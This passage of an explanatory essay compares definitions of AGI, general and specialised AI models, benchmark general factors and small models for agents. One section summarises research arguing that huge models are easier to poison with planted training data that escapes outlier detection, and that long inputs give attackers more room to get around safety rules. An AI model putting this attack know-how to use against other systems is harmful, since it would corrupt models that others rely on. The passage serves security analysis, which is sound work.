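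Goldfeder and colleagues then argue that a definition of AGI must set an achievable goal, be consistent, and provide a way to measure progress. They think Legg and Hutter's definition sets an unachievable goal, because no finite system can do well in every computable environment. They call Hendrycks's and Chollet's definitions inconsistent because both treat human abilities as general. In their view, OpenAI's definition provides no way to measure progress, because checking it would take an ever-growing set of tasks.

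The charge of inconsistency is mostly about the word "general". If Hendrycks and colleagues had called their target "human-range AI", the charge would not apply, even with the same test. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the word matters because it names the goal of a whole field. They argue that people who believe humans are general will aim too low, imitating humans and ignoring valuable tasks that no human can do.

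Their own goal is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to beat humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks beyond human ability. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They favour self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from patterns in unlabelled data, and world models, which let it simulate an action's results before taking it, but they don't insist on one design.

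After LeCun argued against general intelligence on a podcast, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025. According to The Decoder, Hassabis accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. In Hassabis's sense, a general system must be able to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, but it doesn't have to be good at everything. He thinks brains and today's large AI models roughly qualify because both approximate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. He also found it amazing that people invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis, according to The Hans India's *Can AI Ever Match Humans?*

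Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans are neither universal nor general. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, a person has limited memory, time and attention, and can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They are right that Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet. A cheap laptop with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable, so this ability can't be what makes brains impressive. But the fraction of all possible problems that someone can solve is a bad measure too, because hardly any of those problems would ever interest anyone.

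A system that could learn anything important would be general in the ordinary sense of the word. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a research tradition that already defines AGI by adaptation, for example as a computer that adapts to an open environment with limited resources. Superhuman adaptable intelligence belongs in that tradition, even if its inventors call it something else. Their actual objection is to a single system that performs every task at once, such as one AI that both folds proteins and does laundry. But something still has to learn both jobs, and they acknowledge that specialising in a wide range of tasks requires the ability to learn generic knowledge.

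Their definition also has trouble meeting their own third test. Showing that a system can learn to beat humans at any task would require the same ever-growing list of tasks for which they criticize OpenAI. They leave "useful" undefined, suggesting that economic value or social agreement might settle its meaning. If one system learns chess in an hour and contract law in a year, and another does the reverse, we can't tell from speed alone which is closer to the goal, because that depends on how much each skill matters.

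### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, all methods do equally well on average across every possible problem, if each problem counts equally.

A toy example shows why. After a dry day, two forecasters each predict the next two days, one day at a time. Copycat always predicts that tomorrow will be like today, and Contrarian always predicts the opposite. Each day can be dry or wet, so the weather over the two days can turn out in four ways.

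| Actual weather | Copycat's correct forecasts | Contrarian's correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, dry | 2 | 0 |
| Dry, wet | 1 | 1 |
| Wet, dry | 0 | 2 |
| Wet, wet | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **4** | **4** |

Any other rule would also get four forecasts right in total. But real weather tends to persist from one day to the next. If each day has a 70% chance of matching the day before, the four outcomes are no longer equally likely, and Copycat gets 1.4 of the two forecasts right on average, while Contrarian gets 0.6.

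So the theorem rules out a method that is best over all possible problems. A broad learner could still do well on the problems people actually have, because those problems share patterns. Objects stay where we put them, and similar causes tend to have similar effects. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from. But a system specialised in the patterns of the real world could be broad enough to handle both proteins and laundry.

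Legg and Hutter's measure avoids the theorem by giving simpler problems more weight. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, compares specialised algorithms with AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on this measure. A specialised algorithm may do better on a particular set of tests, but as the set grows broader, AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it eventually, provided that AIXI has the same training data. This result shows that "better in general" can have a precise meaning, but it doesn't provide a way to build a general system, because no computer can run AIXI exactly.

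Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist should beat it. This would be decisive if the tasks had nothing in common. But when tasks overlap, learning one can help with others, as arithmetic helps with both accounting and carpentry. Goldfeder and colleagues grant this, but warn of "negative transfer", in which training on one task makes a model worse at another. They also count it in favour of specialisation that some large models route each input to a specialised part of the network. It does support specialisation, but the person using such a model still has a single general system. Only measurement can show whether sharing or interference matters more for a given job.

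### The case for specialised systems

In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) give more practical reasons to specialise. They call a system general if outsiders can ask it to do many tasks. A huge, complicated system that offers one well-defined service therefore counts as specialised.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues first answer some objections. Narrow, repetitive work bores people and can damage their health, but software doesn't get bored. A harder objection comes from statistics. According to Stein's paradox, someone estimating three or more separate quantities can reduce the total expected error by pooling the data, even if the quantities are unrelated. Recommendation systems benefit in a similar way when they predict what a customer will like from the tastes of others like them. The authors reply that pooling can take far more computing,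 and that the paradox assumes all the data is safe to learn from. If it isn't, one malicious contributor can corrupt the results for everyone.

Their argument from robustness builds on this reply. General models usually have many parameters and learn from a vast, varied collection of web pages. Attackers can plant poisoned data to change a model's behaviour, and developers try to catch it by looking for examples that stand out. With so many parameters, clean examples differ from each other in so many ways that poisoned ones no longer stand out. Protecting personal data also gets harder, because the leading method adds a little noise to every parameter. A model that accepts longer inputs also gives attackers more room to get around its safety rules.

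The security argument comes from ordinary software engineering. Engineers divide a complex system into modules, each with one job, so that they can test each module separately and limit the damage a hacked module can do by giving it only the permissions it needs. SHA-256, a function that computes a short fingerprint of a file, has only one job, so experts have been able to study it for decades and use it in almost all modern software. Separate modules can still harm each other. For example, if a program automatically emails whatever a language model writes, an attacker can use the model to spread spam.

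Finally, it is easier to specify exactly what a specialised system does well and what it can't do safely. Modern programming languages let developers write part of this specification into the code and prove that a module satisfies it before anyone uses it. Such proofs are hard to produce for machine-learning systems, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that this is why people now talk of "hallucinations" instead of bugs.

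These arguments support different kinds of narrowness. Limiting a module to one service and few permissions helps even when it contains a general model, as the invoice agent does. Poisoned data is a risk in the model itself, so a narrow assignment won't remove it, and a specialised model with a trillion parameters may carry the same risk. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can fully specify tasks such as translating a text or drafting an email. People use language models for exactly these tasks, so the argument from specification is weakest where a general model is most useful.

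### The politics of the term

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender object to AGI on political grounds. They call it a vague promise of abundance that helps technology executives avoid accountability while collecting billions in private investment and public money. If AGI will soon solve a problem, there seems to be less reason to pay for a solution now. They cite Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who said not to worry about AI's climate emissions because AGI will solve climate change. They also blame the promise of AGI for congressional support for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives had passed when they wrote in June 2025.

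They conclude that claims about AGI are a cover for abandoning the social contract. Schmidt's remark is a good example, since it uses a machine that doesn't exist to excuse real pollution. But their argument also covers people who want AGI regulated because it might be dangerous. Those people are asking for more accountability, and the ban on state laws would have made that harder. They also describe ChatGPT as proficient at one thing, predicting words. That accurately describes its basic operation, but a program that can predict the words of both a legal summary and a working piece of software can do more than one useful job.

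### Is AGI a milestone?

In an essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil, written after OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone. They contrast it with the Manhattan Project's atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that the scientists had succeeded and which changed world politics at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect no such clear sign that AGI has been achieved, and no such immediate effect on the world.

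They argue that AGI's arrival would be unobservable because every kind of definition fails in some way. Definitions based on economic impact describe the world more than the AI system. For example, however capable a system is, it can't do a medical researcher's whole job if society won't let it run large experiments on people. Definitions based on human-like understanding require knowledge of a model's inner workings that researchers don't have, and definitions based on tests encourage developers to tune their models to the tests. Brockman's announcement supports their argument because, while the bomb's detonation was obvious, he left users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI.

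Narayanan and Kapoor add that an announcement of AGI would not help anyone decide what to do. A business would still have to find out whether a product worked for its own customers. They expect the economic effects to take decades to spread, and they think danger depends on the power people give a system as well as on its capability. A government that funded a "Manhattan Project for AGI" would not know when to end the funding.

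People can, however, make AGI matter by writing it into agreements, as OpenAI and Microsoft did. Aguilera Briones points out that whoever controls the definition can move company valuations and trigger or delay regulation. An announcement could matter a lot to investors and lawyers even if engineers learn nothing from it. This is a good reason for contracts to use a criterion that is easier to check.

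Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will improve itself in a rapidly accelerating loop, but they concede they could be wrong, so they want early warning systems for it. They note that definitions of AGI don't capture this danger, since a company might have either AGI or such a loop without having the other.

### What a shared goal is good for

Defenders of AGI as a goal can argue that it coordinates research. There is little direct evidence for this, but Yang, Li and Liu (2026) provide related evidence in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*. They had an AI model sort 191 position papers from these two leading machine-learning conferences, and about three-quarters proposed changes to an existing practice. They contrasted these papers with a few works that had redirected the field, which typically gave other researchers something new to build on or test. AlexNet,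 a neural network from 2012, performed so well on a large collection of labelled images that vision researchers adopted deep learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed five kinds of problem and proposed experiments on each.

Yang and colleagues picked these successes by hand, so they may have missed works that succeeded by argument alone. Still, the examples suggest that a dataset or a list of experiments can coordinate researchers who disagree about where the field should end up. An ambitious goal may also help by attracting talent and money. It doesn't have to crowd out specialised work. Google DeepMind, whose leaders want to build AGI, also built AlphaFold, which Goldfeder and colleagues use as their prime example of specialisation. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) keeps AGI as a description of the breadth that researchers want, and proposes to reach it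 with many specialised systems working together.

AGI is more useful as the name of a possibility to prepare for than as a research goal. Genewein and colleagues use the term loosely, for a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and ask what might come next. They estimate that each year the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Together, these multiply to roughly elevenfold annual growth in effective computing power, which they round down to tenfold. Ten years at that rate would mean a ten-billionfold increase. They stress that the trend may not last and that progress could level off by the end of this decade. Still, a serious chance that the trend will continue deserves some preparation, such as tracking how much AI research AI systems do themselves.

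Genewein and colleagues regard intelligence as a continuum, so they don't think this preparation needs a precise threshold for AGI. They think AGI is more likely to bring a series of changes than one sudden transformation. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a similar view on this point, though they expect far less from the technology. Flood planners don't wait for everyone to agree on what counts as a catastrophe. They choose one water level for closing a road and a higher one for evacuating a street. AI researchers can likewise use "AGI" for the broad possibility, as long as they use more specific measurements to decide what to build and when to stop.

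## Do general models outperform specialised ones?

Goldfeder and colleagues expect a specialist to beat a system that divides its effort among many tasks. Whether it does depends on how much the tasks have in common. To study this, some researchers check whether the models that do best on one test also do best on the rest, while others compare a general model with a specialised one on the same task.

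### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Later psychologists found the same pattern in nearly every set of mental tests. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly. Psychologists summarise the pattern with a general factor, a single number for each person that accounts for as much of the variation in everyone's scores as possible. Researchers can calculate a general factor for language models by treating the models as people and the benchmarks as tests.

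The arithmetic is easiest when every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation, r. Rescale the scores so that each benchmark has a variance (a measure of how widely the models' scores differ) of 1. With k benchmarks, the total variance is then k. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most of this total. In this simple case equal weights work best, and the resulting first component has a variance of 1 + (k − 1)r. Its share of the total is therefore:

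share = [1 + (k − 1)r] / k

If four benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.90, the first principal component explains (1 + 3 × 0.90) / 4 = 92.5% of the variance. If they correlate at 0.43, it explains 57%. Even four uncorrelated benchmarks would give 25%, so these percentages mean little without the number of benchmarks.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) calculated the share of variance explained by the first component for four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. Among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the average correlation was 0.90 and the share was 92%, as the formula predicts. OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Among models released since then, the average correlation was only 0.43 and the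 share was 64%.

The formula gives 57% for a correlation of 0.43, but the real figure is higher because the correlations are uneven. Equal weights would capture 57% however the correlations were spread around their average, but the method can capture more by giving more weight to benchmarks that correlate strongly with each other. Suppose three benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.8, and the fourth correlates with each of them at only 0.06. The average is still 0.43, but a component built almost entirely from the first three explains 65%. In a case like this, the "general" factor is almost unrelated to scores on the fourth benchmark.

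Krakauer thinks the fall from 92% to 64% reflects a change in how companies build models. In 2023 they all made larger models and trained them on more data, which improved everything together. Later, some invested in long reasoning and others in programming or tool use.

This is plausible, but his samples are tiny, with eight models in the earlier group and four in the later one. He acknowledges that no valid significance test is possible with four models and four benchmarks. When he randomly shuffled the scores of seven models from mid-2024, one shuffle in twenty produced a first component that explained 64% or more of the variance, so four models could easily produce that figure by luck. The benchmarks had also become too easy. Once nearly every model scores above 90%, small chance differences determine the ranking, and the correlations fall even if the models are as general as before.

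Krakauer gets a more reliable comparison by adding a benchmark of doctoral-level science questions. With all five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% for the seven 2023–24 models to 77% for the seven released between April and September 2024. Random shuffling almost never produces shares that high, so both groups have a general factor, but that test doesn't show that the fall was more than chance.

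Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. They took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates until 591 were left. All the correlations between their twelve tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and the general factor explained about 66% of the variance. The formula would give 75%, but their figure is lower because their method excludes variance specific to one test or shared only by the tests of knowledge and reading. Their 66% is therefore not directly comparable with Krakauer's 64%.

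They warn that their tests may have been too similar, which would make any general factor look stronger. None measured spatial ability, for example. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in ten popular benchmarks across 156 models, and treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, since many measure the same thing. The number of factors is also unsettled. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that an earlier study by Burnell and colleagues found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

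### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one number summarises a model's scores fairly well, researchers can use it to compare models that were never given the same tests. This is useful for comparing models from 2021 with today's, because questions that distinguish between models from one period are too easy or too hard for those from the other. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method for putting old and new benchmarks on one scale. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

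The method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. It then predicts the model's score with an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer adjusts all the values together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2, the curve predicts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 12% and GPT-5 88%. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an index value.

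According to Epoch AI, the highest score on its index of overall model capability has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't use long reasoning. Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. So reasoning models sped up overall progress, even though, on Krakauer's account, they may also have made abilities less uniform. Both can be true because a model's average can rise quickly while some of its abilities lag.

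The index can't prove that models have one general ability, because it assumes a single dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tested this assumption. The index predicted real scores well across 39 benchmarks. But in a principal component analysis of the raw data, which doesn't assume a single dimension, the first component captured only about half the variance. The second component, which was barely distinguishable from noise, separated models that are good at agent tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. A colleague of the researcher recognised this pattern as "Claude" because Anthropic's models filled the top five places.

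Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reported that Claude models were still better at software engineering than their general scores would suggest. They had tended to be worse at mathematics than those scores would suggest, but in the two most recent models the gap had shrunk to within a point. Someone choosing a model for a single job should therefore look at results for that kind of work as well as the overall index.

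### Why the correlations are hard to interpret

Steady progress in language models inflates all these correlations. Among children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary and swimming speed are strongly correlated because older children are better at both. Similarly, almost every new language model beats the old ones at almost everything. Krakauer found that release date alone accounts for 47% of the variance in scores on the school-arithmetic benchmark and 72% on the doctoral-level science questions. This would produce a correlation of √(0.47 × 0.72), or about 0.58, between the two benchmarks even if they had nothing else in common.

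Krakauer corrected for this by analysing how far each model scored above or below what was expected for its release date. On the five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. All the correlations were still positive, so progress over time explains only part of the general factor. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. One of those benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on nearly any test.

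*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis (Kearns, 2026), raises a related problem, arguing that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. In Kearns's alternative statistical model, size affects several separate abilities, which then affect the scores, with an allowance for measurement error. This model fitted the data better without a dominant factor, and it better predicted results on tests it hadn't seen. However, size correlated at 0.54 with the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's sample, so a straight-line relation with size accounts for only about 29% of the differences between models on that factor.

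Whether model size explains the general factor hardly matters to a buyer. If adding parameters improves scores in law, arithmetic and history together, a larger general model is probably a good choice for all three. The explanation matters more for judging whether models have anything like general intelligence, because many separate abilities could improve together without a single ability underlying them.

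The Epoch essay describes two ways the correlations could arise. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but companies pay for this because customers want them all. Similarly, pupils at rich schools may do better in both music and chemistry because the school can afford good teachers for each. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds.

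The essay treats Claude's uneven abilities as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on programming didn't automatically make its models exceptional at mathematics. Companies also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if skills transferred easily. In a contingent world, a firm with a specialised system and unique data could keep its lead for years, because general models would improve in its field only if somebody paid for the training, whereas in a deep world general progress would eventually erase that lead.

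These studies can't show whether general models beat specialised ones at the specialists' own work. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being excellent in its field, and AlphaFold couldn't be tested this way at all.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of training machines by reward, made the best-known argument that general approaches win. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he writes that AI researchers keep building their knowledge of a field into their programs, which helps at first, but that these programs eventually lose to simpler ones that use more computing power. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion by searching through huge numbers of possible moves, which disappointed researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of the game. Sutton describes the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.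 He expects search and learning to keep winning because computing power keeps getting cheaper, while adding human knowledge by hand doesn't get easier.

Sutton's essay is about methods, although people often use it to argue that general models will replace specialised ones. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, used the search and learning that Sutton recommends, but it could only play Go. His argument is a good reason to expect systems full of hand-written rules to fall behind. We can't use it to predict what will happen when a specialised system uses the same learning methods as a general one and has better data for the job.

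### Finance and medicine

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg tested the value of better data. It trained a language model with 50 billion parameters on ordinary text and financial documents, many of them from its own archive. Wu, Irsoy and colleagues report in *BloombergGPT* that the model beat general models of similar size on financial tasks.

Within months of BloombergGPT's release, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared it with GPT-4 in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* One task was to answer a series of questions about the numbers in a company's financial report. BloombergGPT got about 43% right, and GPT-4 got about 76% without any special training in finance. This suggests that a company that trains its own model can lose its advantage very quickly when a much stronger general model appears. It doesn't mean that the financial data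 was useless, because GPT-4 was trained with far more computing power.

Medicine is a similar case. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which was trained specially for medical questions, scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reported 90.2% for GPT-4 just from changing how it was asked. For each question, software found similar questions with worked answers and put them in the prompt. GPT-4 then reasoned step by step and answered several times with the options in a different order, and the software took the most common answer. These additions in effect specialised the workflow, but they left the model unchanged.

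Neither comparison shows what specialised training adds, because the models differed in many other ways. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* by comparing medical models with the general models they were built from, and looking for the best prompt for each model separately. When the prompt included three worked examples, the medical language model was better in 12% of comparisons and worse in 38%, with no clear difference in the rest. Some of the reported benefits of medical training apparently came from prompts that suited the medical model.

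These results concern knowledge that is already in public textbooks and papers. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with private data in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*. They trained small models on a New York hospital system's patient notes, then trained them further to predict outcomes such as whether a patient would return within 30 days. One with a billion parameters beat general models up to 70 times larger, even after those had received the same further training. The general models' original training had not included records like these, and textbooks don't show which patients at a particular hospital tend to come back. Without the further training, the specialised models too did badly on most of the tasks.

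### Four scientific tasks

The clearest recent comparison is in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026), which tests both kinds of model on four tasks from astronomy and genetics. Other scientists had already published a specialised model for each task. The general models were language models from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family, and they answered directly, without tools.

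| Task | General model alone | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Answering multiple-choice astronomy questions | 0.967 | 0.671 |
| Estimating the redshift of galaxies from images | −2.701 | 0.753 |
| Recognising promoters in human DNA | −0.030 | 0.746 |
| Predicting how RNA molecules fold | 0.000 | 0.735 |

A perfect score is 1 on each task, but the scales differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable. Redshift is the stretching of a galaxy's light, which astronomers use to work out its distance. The general model scored −2.701 on redshift, much worse than the 0 it would have scored by always guessing the average. Promoters are stretches of DNA where cells begin to read a gene, and a score of about 0 on that task means the model did no better than chance.

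On the astronomy questions, the general model easily beat AstroSage-8B, a language model with extra training in astronomy. Its developers had presented it in 2025 as equal to GPT-4o, a leading general model of the previous year. AstroSage-8B has only eight billion parameters, far fewer than the general models that have since overtaken it, so size may explain much of the gap. But specialised language models tend to fall behind in this way, because their developers adapt a model that is available at the time and other companies then release better ones.

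On the other three tasks, the general model was useless by itself. Language models train on few galaxy images or long DNA sequences, and knowing a lot about galaxies doesn't help them measure a galaxy's redshift from a blurry image. The specialised models had trained directly on that kind of data.

### Protein structures and weather forecasts

Specialised systems have produced some of AI's greatest scientific successes. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a complicated shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a Google DeepMind system that learned to predict the shape from the order of the molecules in the chain. In a 2020 competition, its typical error was about one ten-billionth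 of a metre, roughly the width of an atom, and the next best method's error was almost three times as large. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Protein folding was an unusually good problem for machine learning. Biologists had spent decades measuring protein structures and had put about 170,000 of them in a public database. Success was also easy to measure, by checking how closely a predicted shape matched the measured one. Every two years, the competition's organisers tested methods on unpublished structures, so researchers couldn't score well just by tuning to known answers.

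AlphaFold's history partly supports Sutton. The 2021 version had a lot of knowledge about proteins and geometry built into its design. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, uses a simpler and more general design that works directly with the positions of atoms, and it can handle DNA, RNA and drug molecules as well as proteins. But it still can't do anything outside molecular biology.

Weather forecasting had similar advantages, with decades of records to train on and a daily check on whether forecasts were right. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, a system trained on 39 years of global weather records. It was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, such as temperature at a given height several days ahead. GraphCast could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on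 a single specialised chip, whereas the conventional forecast solves physics equations on a supercomputer. In 2025 the European weather centre, which produces that conventional forecast, began running its own machine-learned model alongside it.

These systems rely more on the old methods than such results suggest. GraphCast was trained on records that combine measurements with the output of a physics model, which scientists used to fill in the places and times where nobody had taken measurements. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhang and colleagues found that conventional forecasts are still better at predicting record heat, cold and wind. Record-breaking events are, by definition, more extreme than anything in the historical data, and they are often the events people most need to be warned about.

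### General models in mathematics and biology

General models have had their greatest scientific success in mathematics, where they have overtaken specialised systems. In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took days of computing. A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary language within the contest's time limit.

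FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch commissioned from mathematicians. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5% of them when Epoch launched the set in July 2025. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, and it then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the whole FrontierMath collection, but the corrections can't explain most of the increase.

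Solving a problem with a known answer is easier than finding new mathematics. OpenAI announced two new results about the gaps between prime numbers when it launched Astra. In October 2026 it published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which released 722 manuscripts written by a model that it hadn't made public. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and that the result is new and worth having. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Independent mathematicians had not verified the collection, so the number of actual discoveries is still unknown. Because the model is unreleased, outsiders also can't test how well it does anything besides mathematics.

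In mathematics, as in protein folding, there is a reliable way to tell whether an answer is right, so developers can have a model attempt millions of problems and reward it when it succeeds. Unlike protein folding, mathematics is already written in words and symbols, which language models can read and produce. A clear measure of success helps both general and specialised models, so it doesn't favour specialists by itself. Specialists have an advantage when the data is also unlike anything in a general model's training.

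Biology provides a more doubtful example. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new system of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (New York Times, 2026) reported that a group in Copenhagen had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. A model that helps scientists interpret their own results may be very useful, but this case is poor evidence that a general model can make discoveries by itself.

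Companies' test results don't settle the matter either. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that it believes its newest general model is the best in the world for scientists. It cites a test of scientific work on a computer, where the model scored nine percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra. But this compares two general models and doesn't show that either could replace AlphaFold.

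### When each kind of model wins

A specialised model is likely to outperform a general one when its developers have plenty of relevant data that general models lack, and when they can measure success clearly. It also helps if the task is stable. The way proteins fold doesn't change, so a good system for predicting their shapes, such as AlphaFold, won't quickly go out of date. Jiang and colleagues' hospital models meet these conditions almost as well, although hospital procedures do change.

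A general model has the advantage when the relevant knowledge is public and written down, and when users' requests can't all be listed in advance. Someone who asks an agent to check a contract may next want a summary for a colleague or a polite email to the other side. A model trained only to classify contract clauses can't do either. Most of the office work that Ng wants agents to do is like this. Even if a specialised language model is better today, its owner has to keep retraining it to stay ahead of the next general model.

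A specialised model that performs slightly worse than a general one may still be the better choice if it is much cheaper to run. This trade-off applies most directly to small models used inside agents.

Developers can also specialise everything except the model, as Ng's teams do. OpenAI says Astra for Law, its configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra for lawyers, does better than the ordinary version on a test of legal assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains that work containing an invented citation scores zero on the test's main measure. The reported improvement needs independent confirmation because it is OpenAI's claim about its own product.

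### General models that use specialised ones as tools

Since each kind of model is good at different things, developers often combine them. The general model works out what the user wants and prepares the data, and the specialised model does the calculation. A biologist could ask an agent which of twenty proteins might bind to a drug. The agent would interpret the question, which AlphaFold 3 can't do, and look up the proteins' sequences. It would then run AlphaFold 3 on each protein with the drug, since a language model can't reliably predict the shapes itself, and explain the results.

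Wiedmann and colleagues tested this arrangement on their four tasks. They gave agents a computer containing the specialised models and a short description of each. An agent had 5 to 20 minutes to choose a model, write the code to run it and submit an answer. On the DNA and RNA tasks, agents that submitted an answer closed about 85% of the gap between the general model alone and the specialist. However, 38% of the runs on the RNA task ended without an answer.

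Agents closed 75% of the gap on the galaxy task, but only because the general model had scored so low. Their average score of −0.109 was still slightly worse than always guessing the average redshift. The hard part was preparing the images correctly, and an agent that got this wrong could run an excellent model and still produce nonsense.

Some agents received only the task, while others were also told which specialist to use, how to load it or the complete procedure. For the Qwen models, these instructions made more difference than model size or the time allowed, and they made the work cheaper. Claude Sonnet 5, tested separately, benefited even more from extra time.

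The agents were bad at judging when not to use a specialist. On the astronomy questions, the general model could have scored about 97% by answering alone. Instead, agents used AstroSage in 99.8% of runs and averaged about 69%. Almost all of them did so even when nobody had told them which specialist matched the task. The setting may have encouraged this, since the computer was full of specialised models and the instructions described the agent as a researcher. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that the agents may have assumed that a specialist must be better, or may never have tested their own answers. Developers can avoid the problem by testing the general model alone on a few dozen questions with known answers and leaving out any specialist that does worse.

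## Can small models do most of an agent's work?

Small, cheap models would suit more of an agent's work if the software around them could make up for their weaknesses. Andrew Ng argued in 2024 that the workflow around a model can matter more than the model. In *Robots Talk Back, AI Security Risks, Political Deepfakes*, an issue of his newsletter, he cited results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems graded by running the answers. Writing answers directly, GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of the problems and the more capable GPT-4 solved 67.0%. In an agent loop, GPT-3.5 solved up to 95.1%.

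Both models are now long out of date, and the comparison favoured the weaker one because Ng compared the best of several research teams' results for GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 without a loop. Loops help stronger models too, and *Agentic Design Patterns Part 1*, a reprint of the letter, promises in its subtitle to improve both. Programming also suits loops unusually well, because draft code can be run automatically and the model prompted for another draft if it fails. So a good workflow can make up for a weaker model on some tasks, but the weaker model isn't necessarily the better choice once both have a workflow.

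*ToolRM* (2025) describes a similar effect with tool calls. A model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote 32 versions of each call, and a second model picked the best, which raised accuracy from 39.5% to 64.4%. But the second model had 14 billion parameters. The method also helped models with as many as 70 billion parameters, though the smallest gained most.

### The argument for small models

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia argue that agents should use small models by default and call large ones sparingly. They think small models are already good enough for most of an agent's calls, as well as cheaper and easier to work with.

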